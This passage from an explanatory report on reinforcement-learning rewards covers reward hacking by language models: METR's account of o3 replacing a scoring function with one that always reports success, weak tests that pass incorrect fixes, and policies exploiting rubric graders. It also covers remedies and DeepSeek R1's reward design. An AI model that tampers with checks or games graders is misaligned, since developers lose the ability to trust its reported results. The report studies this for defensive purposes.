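No human labels went into the training, but experts in machine learning spent 225 hours evaluating the results, which would cost about $21,000 at $95 an hour. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Nobody carried out the plans, so the result doesn't show that they would produce better research. Criteria drawn from one successful paper may also penalise a sound plan that takes a different approach.

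### Passing the check without doing the task

Automatic checks are open to reward hacking too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a run in which o3 had to write a program that solves coding problems. The model replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program. METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task. Although models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, Barber and Denain's interviewees still ranked it as a top concern.

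A weak test can reward wrong work even without such tampering. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect fixes for 49 of the 500 problems that OpenAI had kept. For 14 of the 49, at least one incorrect fix passed all the tests. The audit cost about $6 in model fees. A model can also write more tests to catch such fixes, but those tests need checking too, because 65 of 105 new tests rejected the correct solution. Discarding those and trying again repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks. The repair depended on having a known correct solution to run the tests against.

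Rubrics have two weak points, the grader and the list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured them separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a policy on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The team counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the training grader had just begun to accept.

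On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to evaluate them, so some of their reported gain may reflect the same weakness.

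A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

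The rubrics' contents suggest a reason. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for penalising errors or unwanted material made up 8.6%. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. Their reference judges are AI models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

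Researchers have started looking for remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. After its policy began writing overviews of answers instead of answers, the checklist study added a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly and without padding. Leaving out criteria at random can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so someone still has to read the policy's answers to find what the rubric missed.

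### Combining checks with learned judgement

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its writing mixed languages and was hard to read, and it did poorly at general tasks. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning that people had helped edit and check. For rewards, it kept automatic checks on questions with known answers and used two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model relied on AI feedback, since an earlier DeepSeek model had labelled its 66,000 training pairs.

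The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps and used the learned rewards only in the final 400, because longer use led to reward hacking. The score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in this stage, while accuracy on the AIME hardly changed (78.1% to 79.8%). The automatic checks had already produced most of the improvement they could in mathematics, and the learned rewards improved answers that no check could score.

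Shen and colleagues used a similar mixture, and found that the automatic checks were the least vulnerable to reward hacking. They got better results by concentrating on mathematics and programming early in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which automatic checks and rubrics worked better together than either did alone.

Combining rewards is harder when both apply to the same answer. Suppose that tests and a rubric for readable code each supply half the reward. A readable program that fails its tests then scores 0.5, the same as an unreadable program that works. The developer can fix this by counting readability only when the tests pass, so that the broken program scores 0. But a correct program that fails because of a faulty test will also score 0, so this is only safe once someone has checked the tests.
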